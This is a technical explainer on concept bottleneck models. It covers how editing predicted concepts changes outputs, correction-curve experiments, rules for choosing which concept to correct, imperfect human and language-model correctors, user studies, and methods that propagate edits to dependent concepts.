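# Editing the concept layer of concept bottleneck models: what changes in the output, and when edits stop making sense

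## What a concept bottleneck model is and what an edit does

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts a set of named concepts from its input, such as whether the bird in a photograph has black wings, and then computes its output, such as the species, from those concepts alone. In an edit, a person overwrites one of the predicted concepts and runs the second stage again to see how the output changes. Most of the literature calls this an intervention.

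Researchers built face and animal recognisers with this design in 2009, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them on accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with deep networks and tested it on two tasks. In the first, the model predicts ten features that radiologists had already scored in 36,369 knee X-rays, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and uses them to grade the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. In the second, it predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and uses them to identify which of 200 species the bird belongs to.

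### The two parts and how to train them

Write x for the input. The concept predictor g maps x to k numbers, the concept activations, one for each concept. The task head f maps those k numbers to the output:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Koh and colleagues took an ordinary image network, resized one layer to have k units, and added a loss that trains each unit to match the label of one concept. The head that follows is small, with three layers for the knee task and a single linear layer for the bird task. Nearly all of the computation therefore happens before the concepts and is as opaque as in any other neural network, so a person can inspect and edit only the last step.

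Later work has changed the source of the concepts more than this basic layout. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-3 to write the list of concepts and replaced human labels with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Its model for ImageNet, a large photograph-classification benchmark, had 4,505 concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one with 4,751. That model compares the image's concept activations with activations computed from each class name, instead of using a fitted linear head.

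Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts.

- **Independent training** fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the output from the true concept labels. Only at test time does f receive g's predictions.
- **Sequential training** fits g first, then fits f on the concepts that g predicts, mistakes included.
- **Joint training** fits both at once, minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. The weight λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ goes to zero the model becomes an ordinary network with no concepts in it, and as λ grows without limit it approaches the sequential one.

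On the birds, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of test images, the joint model 19.9%, and a standard network without concepts 17.5%. On the knees, all three concept models did as well as the standard network or slightly better. The joint model does better than the other two on the birds because training can adjust its concepts to help the task. However, the activations can then carry information beyond the true concept values, which researchers call leakage.

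The training scheme also matters for edits. Independent training fits the head to true concept values, which are what a person enters when correcting a mistake. Sequential and joint training fit the head only to g's predictions, which have a different distribution, so an edit can produce a combination of values unlike any the head was trained on.

g can pass concept values to f in different forms. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared soft values, which are numbers between 0 and 1, with hard values, which are soft values rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. As a compromise, they also tried drawing several random sets of hard values from the soft ones and averaging the resulting outputs. Hard values allow less leakage, but they usually make the unedited model somewhat less accurate.

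### An edit, step by step

Take a small linear head that chooses between class A and class B from three concepts. Its score for A over B is

score = 2.0·c₁ − 1.5·c₂ + 0.5·c₃ − 0.2

Running g once on the image gives the activations, say c = (0.2, 0.7, 0.9). The score is 0.40 − 1.05 + 0.45 − 0.20 = −0.40. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns that into a probability of 0.40 for A, so the model answers B.

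Now suppose we keep the same image but overwrite c₁ with 1, leave c₂ and c₃ as they are, and rerun only the head, not g. The score becomes 2.00 − 1.05 + 0.45 − 0.20 = 1.20, the probability of A rises to 0.77, and the answer flips to A.

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of an edit, in which the user replaces the predicted concepts with another vector c′ and the new output is the head applied to c′. An edit may change one entry or all of them. In the usual experiment, a simulated user changes concepts one after another, and the researchers plot the error against the number of edits. For the birds, Koh and colleagues edited related attributes together, because a person who reports that the wing is red also implies that it is not black.

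With a linear head, an edit changes the score by the weight times the change in the activation, here 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6, whatever the other concepts are. The change in probability does depend on the other concepts, because they affect the starting score. If the score had started at 3.0, the same 1.6 would have moved the probability only from 0.95 to 0.99. Oikarinen and colleagues use this additivity of the score to explain single predictions, by listing the weight times the activation for the concepts that contributed most.

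A nonlinear head does not have that guarantee. Suppose the head above also contains the term −2.0·c₁·c₂. The score for the unedited image is then −0.68, and setting c₁ to 1 raises it only to −0.20, so the answer stays B. If c₂ were 1, the same edit would not change the score. No single number therefore measures how much c₁ matters, and an edit that works on one image may do little on another. Edits can still help more with a nonlinear head than with a linear one. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped less after they replaced the three-layer head with a linear one, and they could not explain why.

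Using hard values also changes the numbers in the calculation. Rounding (0.2, 0.7, 0.9) to (0, 1, 1) gives a score of −1.20 and a probability of 0.23 before any edit. Setting c₁ to 1 then raises the probability to 0.69.

Some models represent each concept with a vector, called an embedding, instead of a single number. An edit in such a model replaces the whole vector with one that represents the corrected concept, as *V-CEM* (De Santis et al., 2025) describes. The steps are the same, but a vector can hold far more information than a number can beyond what the concept's name covers.

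### Which number means "present"

Writing 1 for "present" made sense in the example because the head took values between 0 and 1, but many heads don't. In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, the head takes logits, the raw scores that the logistic function converts into probabilities. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, which can't be written in. Koh and colleagues instead set the concept to the 95th percentile of its logits over the training set for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

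Koh and colleagues themselves called this percentile procedure ad hoc, and they also tried a joint model whose head takes probabilities. Edits worked better in that model, but its error without edits was higher, at 22.4% instead of 19.9%. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) objects to the standard procedure on grounds of probability theory. The right value to write in depends on how the unit's activations are distributed over inputs that have the concept, and the procedure ignores that distribution. The problem is clearest for rare concepts. If only 2% of training images have a concept, the 95th percentile falls among images that lack it. Koh and colleagues kept attributes present in at least 10 of the 200 species, or 5%, so for the rarest attributes the value used for "present" is about at the border between images that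 have the attribute and images that don't.

Setting a concept to 0 causes more trouble than setting it to 1, because the meaning of 0 depends on the scale. A probability of 0 means the concept is absent, but a logit of 0 means a probability of one half. Koh and colleagues rescaled the knee features to have an average of zero over the training set, so a knee with no bone spur gets a negative value, and setting that value to 0 gives it an average amount of bone spur. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale in the same way. In one of their examples, the model mistook a kitchen strainer for a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, with an activation of 2.70 for the concept "a hat". Setting that activation to 0 produced the right answer. The edit replaced a strong hat signal with an average one, which is nearly the same as no hat because most photographs don't contain one. The difference would matter for a concept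 that half of all images share.

A 0 also doesn't mean "unknown", though researchers have used it that way. When part of a bird was out of view, Koh and colleagues set the attributes of that part to 0. Shin and colleagues tested this on images for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so edits should have had no effect. The error rose to more than seven times its starting value. A black tern whose wing is hidden still has black wings, so a 0 for "black wing" counts as evidence against the right species.

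*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, which has the most recent numbers, reports three kinds of edit on the ImageNet validation set, where the unedited model is right 81.7% of the time. Replacing all activations with 0/1 labels from an automatic object detector cut accuracy to 49.4%. Keeping the original activations for the detected concepts and zeroing only the rest cut it almost as much, to 50.7%. This suggests that the zeros cause most of the damage, because the detector misses concepts that are in the picture and the edit then deletes them. The third edit kept all the activations and increased those of the detected concepts. Adding half of the 90th percentile of positive activations raised accuracy to 87.1%, but adding four times that amount lowered it to 77.3%.

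The 87.1% may overstate how well the method works. For the training images, the detector searched only for concepts tied to the image's true class. If the researchers labelled the test images the same way, the labels contained information about the true class. The two drops in accuracy are more credible, because they occurred despite any help from the labels.

### Correction, suppression and forcing

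Edits that work the same way can serve different purposes. A correction sets a concept to its true value for that input. Suppression sets it to "absent" and forcing sets it to "present", whatever the input shows.

On a single image, correction and suppression can be the same edit. Zeroing "a hat" on the strainer image was a correction, because there was no hat. Zeroing it on every image in the test set would be suppression, and would deliberately give the model false information about a photograph of a real bonnet. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) gives a visual example from a model that predicts what a scene will look like. Setting the activations for "moka pot" to 0 made the coffee pots fade out of the predicted image, although they were in the real scene, and setting "pan" to 1 made a pan fade in that was not there.

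Corrections are usually meant to improve accuracy. Suppression and forcing are used to answer "what if" questions, such as whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had found no narrowing of the joint. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats corrections as a special case of what causal theory calls a do-intervention, in which someone sets a variable by hand, regardless of what would normally determine it. Suppression and forcing also fit this description, and differ from corrections only in where the value comes from.

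An edit meant as a correction can introduce an error if its source is wrong. Laguna and colleagues point out that the new values may be the ground truth or only what the user believes. A doctor who misreads an X-ray will force a concept to a false value while thinking she is correcting it. Dataset labels can also be wrong. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most of its photographs had, so a black tern with white underparts is labelled "black underparts", and "correcting" the model to match that label makes the concept wrong for that bird.

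All of these edits change only a value inside the model. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts arthritis from swelling. In their example, swelling does not cause arthritis, but correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its prediction because the two are correlated in patients. An edit can therefore show how the model uses "swelling", but not what would happen to a patient whose knee swelled.

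### Two questions about any edit

Checking whether an edit changes the output is necessary, and it is the easier check. If overwriting a concept leaves the output unchanged, either the head gives that concept no weight in this case, or information is reaching the output by another path. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests both correct and deliberately wrong values, because if a model depends on its concepts, correct values should improve its performance and wrong ones should reduce it. Laguna and colleagues measure the effect as the average drop in task loss after an edit, which they call intervenability.

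The worked example doesn't show whether the output changed as the concept's name implies. Setting c₁ to 1 raised the probability of A from 0.40 to 0.77, and it would have done so whether c₁ was labelled "red wing" or "long beak", because the arithmetic doesn't use the name. Koh and colleagues accordingly made the validity of edits depend on how well the predicted concepts match the true ones. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) turns this into a test. If a model relies on what its concepts mean, replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones should improve its predictions. But Almudévar and colleagues argue that even when a concept can be read accurately from a unit, the unit may also encode other information, which an edit overwrites too.

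Semantic fidelity is the degree to which an edit changes the output as the concept's name implies, and in no other way. A faithful handle is a concept whose edits have that effect because the model uses the concept with that meaning. A unit labelled "black wing" would not be a faithful handle if it responded to open sea in the background, which could happen in a dataset where most birds photographed at sea have black wings. Forcing it would raise the scores of black-winged seabirds, as the name suggests, so tests on seabirds alone would miss the problem. Forcing it on a photograph of a crow would also raise the scores of seabirds, because the model uses the unit as evidence of sea.

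## Correcting wrong concepts and how much accuracy improves

In the usual correction experiment, a program stands in for the user and replaces predicted concept values with the true values from the dataset's labels. The resulting correction curve plots task error against the number of concepts replaced, from the unedited model on the left to a head that uses only true concept values on the right.

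The program overwrites concepts in sequence whether or not they were wrong, so the count on the horizontal axis includes concepts that the model already had right. The bird models that Koh and colleagues trained mispredict only about 3% of concepts, or roughly four of the 112 on a typical photograph. But Shin and colleagues found that a single wrong concept raised the task error by 25%, so those few mistakes matter a good deal. A correction curve therefore depends on how soon the program reaches the wrong concepts as well as on how the head uses the correct values.

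### The first correction curves

On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in the same order for every knee, having chosen that order on a separate validation set. Correcting the first two of the ten concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from a little over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The true concept values came mostly from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues took the improvement as a hint that one radiologist and the model together might outperform either alone. They did not test this with a human study. On the bird images, they corrected whole groups of related attributes in random order, and the error fell substantially only after several groups.

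Models that did about equally well before any edit responded very differently to corrections. The independent and sequential bird models had nearly the same initial error and equally accurate concept predictors, but corrections helped the independent model more, as expected, because its head was trained on true concept values. On the knee task, the independent model started slightly behind the other two, with an error of 0.435 against 0.418, but finished ahead of them once the program had replaced all ten concepts. A joint model trained with very little weight on its concepts got slightly worse with corrections.

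The mismatch between predicted and true concept values doesn't fully explain the difference. On the knee task, models with a linear head gained less from corrections even when the models compared were independent, with heads trained on true values, and had similar errors before editing. Neither task accuracy nor concept accuracy before editing was enough to predict how much corrections would help.

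The bird curves also make the method look more effective than it is. All birds of a species share the same concept labels, so entering all 112 true values effectively identifies the species. Accordingly, when Shin and colleagues corrected every concept, the error fell to 0% on the birds but stayed at about 29% on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease photographs. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, repeated the bird experiment on 25 species with the raw labels that annotators had given each photograph. Correcting everything raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%, but correcting up to ten of the 312 attributes raised it only to 42.5%. These numbers come from a single training run with a weak starting model, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but they suggest that the smooth early gains on the standard bird dataset are partly due to its cleaned-up labels.

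### Choosing which concept to correct first

Experts have limited time, so the order of corrections matters. Shin and colleagues compared several rules that score every concept and correct the highest-scoring ones first. Here, ĉᵢ is the predicted probability that concept i is present, ŷ is the model's current class probabilities, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the class probabilities it would give with concept i set to 0 or to 1.

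- Random order is the baseline, and is what Koh and colleagues used for the birds.
- The uncertainty rule starts with the concept whose probability is closest to one half. Its score is 1/|ĉᵢ − 0.5|.
- The contribution rule uses the slope of the head. It adds up |ĉᵢ · ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ| over all classes j.
- The expected-change rule estimates how far a correction would move the output: (1 − ĉᵢ)·KL(ŷ₀‖ŷ) + ĉᵢ·KL(ŷ₁‖ŷ). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.
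- The expected-certainty rule estimates how much surer a correction would make the model: H(ŷ) − (1 − ĉᵢ)·H(ŷ₀) − ĉᵢ·H(ŷ₁), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Shin and colleagues print this score with the opposite sign, but their description in words fits the version here.

Another rule tested was to start with the concept that the model had most wrong. It worked very well, but it requires the true concept values in advance, so it only shows how much the other rules could improve.

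The rules can rank concepts differently, as the three-concept example from the previous section shows. With activations of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the uncertainty scores are 3.3, 5.0 and 2.5, so the expert would check c₂ first. The expected-change scores are 0.070, 0.056 and 0.003, which puts c₁ first. The activation of 0.2 indicates that c₁ is probably absent, but the head gives c₁ the largest weight, and if c₁ is actually present, correcting it changes the answer from B to A.

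On the birds, random order took 43 corrections to halve the error and the uncertainty rule took 12. The saving is smaller when the expert answers by group: 11 of the 28 groups in random order against 7 with the uncertainty rule. The comparison by group is probably closer to how people answer. (Some newer models pass a correction on to related concepts automatically, which the next section describes.)

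No rule was best in every setting. On SkinCon the expected-change rule did best, but its lead over random order was smaller. The expected-certainty rule did worse than random order on sequential and joint models. On synthetic data, it was the best practical rule when classes came in families of ten with similar concepts, but worse than random order when every class had its own pattern.

The expected-change rule also needs 2k + 2 runs of the head, or 226 for the 112 bird concepts. Shin and colleagues constructed cases in which this extra computation outweighs the savings, but they consider these cases hypothetical because an expert's time costs far more than running a small network. Results improved further when a batch of images shared one correction budget, so that hard images got more corrections than easy ones.

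Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined uncertainty and effect on the output in one score and subtracted the price of asking:

score = α · uncertainty + β · importance − γ · cost

Chauhan and colleagues' method, CooP, asks the expert for the value of the highest-scoring concept, updates the prediction and repeats until the budget runs out. They tune the weights α, β and γ on a small validation set. The cost term is useful for chest X-rays, where a layperson can spot a fracture or a support device, but recognizing an enlarged heart requires a nurse or physician, and some findings require a radiologist. On birds, knee X-rays and chest X-rays, they report accuracy gains of 5–10% over competing methods after five questions.

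The importance term, as defined, can understate a concept's effect. It averages the output over both possible values of the concept before comparing the result with the current output, so a possible rise and a possible fall can cancel out. In the three-concept example, c₁ gets an importance below 0.001, although setting it to 1 flips the answer.

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, changed the head as well as the order in which concepts are corrected. They rounded the concepts to 0 or 1 and trained a sum of short decision trees to imitate the original head. Each path through a tree checks up to three concepts, and the expert starts with the path whose contribution varies most between classes.

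They tested this on TravelingBirds, a version of the bird dataset in which Koh and colleagues gave each species one kind of background in training and another in testing. Correcting seven combinations made the trees as accurate as the linear head was after 30 corrections. However, seven combinations can cover as many as 21 concepts, so an expert may save less time than it seems. Before any corrections, the trees are also less accurate than the linear head (47.9% against 51.8%). The trees take 0s and 1s while the linear head takes percentile values, and this difference may explain part of the trees' advantage. A cleaner comparison kept the linear head and changed only the order of corrections, and the order from the trees still did much better than one based on the linear head's own weights.

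Shen and colleagues found the same on text, using misclassified news articles and restaurant reviews labelled by three doctoral students. Correcting concepts in the order from the trees took the fewest corrections to reach the right answer, while the order from the linear head's weights did worse than a random order. The model rated one review at five stars instead of four because it put too much weight on "Customer Expectations", a concept the review didn't contain. Only the order from the trees selected that concept for correction, and that one correction fixed the rating.

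### Measuring the gain, and editing a network that has no concept layer

Curves are awkward to compare and can't serve directly as a training objective, so Laguna and colleagues condense them into one number. With L for the task loss and the notation of the previous section,

intervenability = E[ L(f(g(x)), y) − L(f(c′), y) ]

E averages over the test examples and over edited concept vectors c′ drawn from a distribution π, which describes which concepts the corrector changes, how many, and to what values. If the corrector replaces a random subset of concepts with their true values, the formula matches the standard experiment. The result is positive when the edits reduce the loss on average and negative when they increase it.

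In the three-concept example, suppose the right answer is A and c₁ really is present. The loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.91 before the correction and −ln 0.77 = 0.26 after it, so this image contributes 0.65 to the average. Because the result depends on π, two intervenability scores are comparable only if they come from the same selection rule and the same number of corrections. Intervenability also measures improvement rather than final accuracy, so a poor model with much room to improve can score higher than a good one.

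Laguna and colleagues also edit ordinary networks, which have no concept layer. Koh and colleagues had pointed out that this is difficult because, even if a concept can be read from a network's activations, it is unclear how to change them so that only that concept changes. Laguna and colleagues use a three-step method.

1. Pick an intermediate layer with activations z and train a probe q, a small model that predicts the concepts from z. This takes only a small set of examples with concept labels.
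2. Given the desired concept values c′, search for new activations z′ that minimise λ·L_c(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). L_c is the concept loss, so the first term pulls z′ towards activations that the probe reads as c′. The second is the distance from the original activations, and λ sets the balance between the two.
3. Feed z′ into the remaining layers to get the new output.

If the probe is linear and the edit changes one concept, the search moves z along the probe's weight vector, because a perpendicular move would add distance without changing the probe's prediction. The output then changes only if the later layers respond to that direction.

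To make the networks respond to edits, Laguna and colleagues fine-tune the later layers to lower the task loss after edits. They leave the earlier layers unchanged, so the probe still fits. Fine-tuning made corrections considerably more effective, and on chest X-rays the fine-tuned networks had higher intervenability than CBMs. But this training rewards any response that brings the output closer to the right label, whether or not it fits the concept's name. High intervenability is therefore good evidence that corrections help, but much weaker evidence that the output responds to an edit as the concept's name implies.

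### Correctors who make mistakes

All the curves so far are based on the assumption that the corrector is always right. Skirzyński and colleagues dropped this assumption in a benchmark of synthetic images of cartoon robots. A formula classifies each robot as a Glorp or a Drent from body parts such as a round head, pointy feet or knees. An ordinary network classifies 88% of the robots correctly. A standard CBM with seven concepts from that formula gets 84.5% before any correction.

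The researchers compared three correctors. The first always supplies the true value. The second is a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on each concept. The third is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which answers questions about a sharper version of the image than the CBM receives.

For each robot, a selection rule calculates how likely a correction is to change the predicted type. If the probability is 20% or less, the robot's predicted concepts are left unchanged. Otherwise, the corrector replaces up to one, up to three or all of them. The researchers ran this on the seven concepts from the formula and on a more realistic list, the "discovered" concepts, which has separate entries for the six foot types in the training images instead of one entry for pointy feet.

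| Concepts | Corrector | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the formula | Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| From the formula | Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| From the formula | Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Discovered | Always right | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Discovered | Simulated expert | 77.6% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
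| Discovered | Language model | 77.6% | 80.5% | 80.7% | 80.3% |

In the standard CBM, the language model's corrections raised accuracy by about three points with the discovered concepts. With the concepts from the formula, they lowered it by at most one point, which is not far above the variation between training runs. The corrections lowered accuracy more in the benchmark's three other designs, which all let the label predictor use image information beyond the listed concepts. Accuracy fell in 17 of 18 comparisons with those designs, by up to 6.6 points.

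The simulated expert helps more than the language model because it is more accurate about knees, even though both answer about 80% of the questions correctly overall. Knees are the concept that most often needs correcting, because the CBM can't detect them in its small images and its predictions for them are guesses. The language model's answers about knees are also guesses, though it does better on the other parts, while the expert is right about knees 80% of the time.

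Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed this by swapping only the two correctors' answers on knees. With up to one correction on the concepts from the formula, the language model's result rose from 83.9% to 88.5% and the expert's fell from 88.6% to 84.0%. Flash-Lite is a small model, and a stronger one might detect the knees. But the same problem would occur wherever a language model and the CBM it corrects fail on the same concept.

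The expert's results got worse with more corrections, falling from 88.6% with up to one correction to 86.0% with all of them. A likely reason is that the first correction usually concerns the knees, where being right 80% of the time is better than guessing. Later corrections concern parts that the CBM already recognises well, so the expert's wrong answers replace the model's right ones.

The table also shows that a larger gain from correction can come with lower final accuracy. Given true values for every concept, the CBM gained 8.1 points with the discovered concepts and 7.5 with those from the formula, but with the discovered concepts it ended 6.3 points lower and stayed below the ordinary network. The discovered list has no entry for four of the ten foot types in the test images, and correction can't add missing concepts. Three other lists, which the researchers built with automatic tools,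 did worse still. The standard CBM lost accuracy on them even when every correction was right, for reasons covered in later sections.

Another experiment, by Skirzyński and colleagues, reproduces Koh and colleagues' finding under controlled conditions. They constrained the head's weight on knees to be non-negative, as a practitioner plausibly might, and the weight went to zero. The constrained CBM was more accurate before corrections because it no longer relied on a guess, but correcting every concept improved it by only one or two points. The unconstrained model improved by about eight points and finished ahead.

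In the benchmark's second task, a CBM checks completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It refers a board to a human when it isn't sure enough to meet a target of 99% accuracy. The human can then verify individual rows, columns or blocks instead of the whole board. Skirzyński and colleagues measure the work saved as the share of boards that the model settles minus the share of concepts that the human verifies.

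With sharp images, verifying up to three concepts per referred board raised the work saved from 79.8% to 81.9%. With no limit, it fell to 74.5%, although that figure varied widely between training runs. Further checks didn't help because about 42% of the referred boards stayed unsettled even with every concept set to its true value. The remaining fault was in the head, which concept corrections don't change. A board is valid only if all 27 concepts hold, but the head had learned a weighted sum and gave boards with two violations an 89% probability of being valid.

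### How people use editable concepts

Simulated experts answer whatever the program asks, but in practice people may have to notice a wrong concept themselves and decide to change it. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied this with 705 participants in two experiments. In the first, people did the familiar task of judging whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts that are open to interpretation, such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the second, they did the unfamiliar task of telling two species of sparrow apart, using features that are easy to see, such as a striped chest.

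Each participant classified ten items under one of four conditions: no help, the model's predicted label only, the label with six detected concepts, or the label with six concepts that they could change to see the prediction update. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

| Help from the model | Emails: participants' accuracy | Sparrows: participants' accuracy |
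|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, participants did better with any kind of help than with none, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between those given the label alone, fixed concepts or editable concepts. Seeing the concepts made people less likely to repeat the model's errors. When its label was wrong, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. On the sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without help, but the label-only group did not. Editable concepts had no significant advantage over the label alone in either experiment, and the best groups were only three percentage points above the model's own 80%.

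About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises the sparrow group's accuracy to 86%, which is just significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). The people who chose to edit may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains all of the difference, because excluding non-editors made no difference on the emails. Still, the comparison is no longer randomized, so the result would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

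Participants were more likely to change wrong concepts than right ones. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, and they classified 88% of the birds correctly when they edited, compared with 79% when they didn't. On the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and editing made no difference to accuracy. These email rates imply that people spoiled more concepts than they fixed if fewer than about 29% of the detected concepts were wrong. For the sparrows, the break-even point is about 13%.

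In both experiments, people left most of the wrong concepts uncorrected. The screen didn't indicate which of the six concepts were doubtful, so the study didn't test how people would do with a selection rule to guide them. Editing may also have made people think less of the model. In both experiments, people who used the editing feature gave lower ratings than the label-only group when asked whether the system could outperform a human novice, although overall trust didn't differ significantly.

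## Editing one concept when others depend on it

In a standard CBM, overwriting one concept leaves every other concept at its predicted value, even when the new value makes some of those predictions unlikely or impossible. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna et al., 2024) gives the example of a yellow warbler whose primary colour the model gets wrong. When a user corrects the primary colour to yellow, there is good reason to expect a yellow crown too, but the model's value for the crown doesn't change.

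The problem is worse for concepts that exclude each other. Suppose a model is given an image of a crow and wrongly predicts 0.9 for "all white" wings and 0.1 for "all black". It scores crow against gull as 2 × black − 2 × white, which gives a score of −1.6 and a probability of 0.17 for crow. Setting "all black" to 1 raises the score only to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55, because the 0.9 for "all white" still lowers the score. Setting "all white" to 0 as well raises the score to 2.0 and the probability to 0.88.

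With a linear head, the outdated value cancels most of the correction. A nonlinear head is less predictable. If it was trained on true concept values, its training data contained no wing that was both all black and all white, so training did not determine its output for that combination.

Correcting a whole group of attributes at once, as Koh and colleagues did in their bird experiments, keeps the attributes within a group such as wing colour consistent with each other. But it does not account for links between groups, such as the one between a white wing and a white belly. Researchers have tried several ways to update the other concepts when one is corrected.

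### Training a network to update the other concepts

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, put a small network v between the concept predictor and the head. After each correction, v receives the full list of concept values c̃, some set by the user and the rest predicted, and outputs a new list. A fixed rule then restores the user's values, so that the network can't overwrite them:

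u(c̃)ᵢ = c̃ᵢ if the user has set concept i, and v(c̃)ᵢ if not

Training v requires only the concept labels already used to train the CBM. A program simulates a complete session, correcting one concept after another until all are set, and v learns to reduce the concept loss averaged over every step. The CBM can stay frozen, so v can also be added to an existing model.

The table shows how many corrections a sequentially trained CBM needed to reach a given target. The animal dataset, Animals with Attributes 2, has 50 classes and 85 attributes.

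| Target | Without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: concept loss down to a tenth | 23 | 11 |
| Birds: 93.9% accuracy | about 24 | about 16 |
| Animals: concept loss down to a tenth | more than 60 | about 16 |
| Animals: 98% accuracy | 19 | 12 |

On the birds, each correction covers one of the 28 attribute groups, and correcting every group gives 93.9% accuracy. The model starts at about 68%, so on the way to 93.9%, realignment raises the average gain per correction from 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points. On the animals, where accuracy starts near 90%, the average gain rises from 0.4 to 0.7 points.

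Much of the saving comes from choosing better concepts to correct. Once a user has confirmed a white wing, realignment can raise the model's confidence about the belly, so a rule that selects the most uncertain concept moves on to a different one. When Singhi and colleagues based the rule on the original predictions instead of the updated ones, realignment still helped, but much less. The network also adapts to the order of corrections used in training. When corrections came in random order, a network trained on random order did better than one trained on the uncertainty rule. People who choose for themselves what to correct follow neither order, so they may gain less than the results in the table.

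The shared species labels that make the bird correction curves look better than they should may also help realignment, because the network can learn to recognise the species from a few true values and fill in the rest. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with separate labels for each image, the area under the concept-loss curve fell only from 1.59 to 1.52, compared with 6.71 to 3.15 on the birds. Singhi and colleagues attribute the small gain to CelebA having only eight concepts, with noisy labels. Their explanation is also plausible, and their experiments don't separate the two.

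### Conditioning a joint distribution on the edit

Vandenhirtz and colleagues build the dependencies between concepts into the concept predictor. Their stochastic CBM predicts a multivariate normal distribution over the concept logits, with a mean μ for each concept and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the logits vary together. To make a prediction, the model draws 100 sets of logits, converts each set into 0/1 concepts, and averages the head's outputs across the sets.

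An edit then uses the standard formula for conditioning a normal distribution. Write S for the edited concepts, R for the rest, and η′ for the logits that the user's values imply. The rest get a new mean and covariance:

μ̄ = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S)

Σ̄ = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

Take two concepts whose logits have a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.8, and means of −1 and −0.5. Setting the first logit to 2 moves it up by 3, so the second mean moves up by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, from −0.5 to 1.9. The logistic function turns those two means into probabilities of 0.38 and 0.87. The second concept has gone from probably absent to probably present, although nobody touched it. Its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, because knowing the first concept leaves less doubt about the second. (Averaging over the spread of the logits, as the model does when it samples, gives 0.40 and 0.86.)

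The result depends on the logit chosen for the edit, and the percentile rule from Koh and colleagues can move the other concepts in the wrong direction. Suppose the model predicts 3 for the first logit and the 95th percentile is 2. Confirming that the concept is present would then lower its logit by 1 and the mean of the second logit by 0.8.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore choose the logit that makes the user's value most likely, provided it moves toward that value and stays within a 99% confidence region around the prediction. For a single concept with a variance of 1, the region extends 2.58 to either side. In the example, the first logit could rise only to 1.58, and the second concept's probability would reach 0.83. They use this logit only to update the other concepts, and the head receives the edited concept as 0 or 1.

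On the birds, the stochastic CBM was slightly more accurate than a comparable standard one before any correction (69.9% against 67.7%), and its accuracy rose faster with corrections, especially the first few. An older design also captures dependencies, by predicting concepts in a fixed sequence, each from the image and the concepts before it. It took about 15 times as long to run and matched or beat the stochastic CBM only when nearly all concepts had been corrected.

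Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, added the covariance to an already trained CBM and left the rest of the model frozen. This took 740 seconds of training, compared with 8,134 for a stochastic CBM built from scratch. The area under the correction curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, was 0.955 for the standard CBM, 0.967 for the stochastic CBM and 0.968 for the add-on. Simulating corrections during training raised the add-on's score to 0.970 but took 14,084 seconds. The differences look small because all the models are close to perfect for most of the 112 corrections. The add-on trained without simulated corrections was behind the full stochastic CBM for the first few corrections, which are the ones a busy expert would make. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only the bird dataset.

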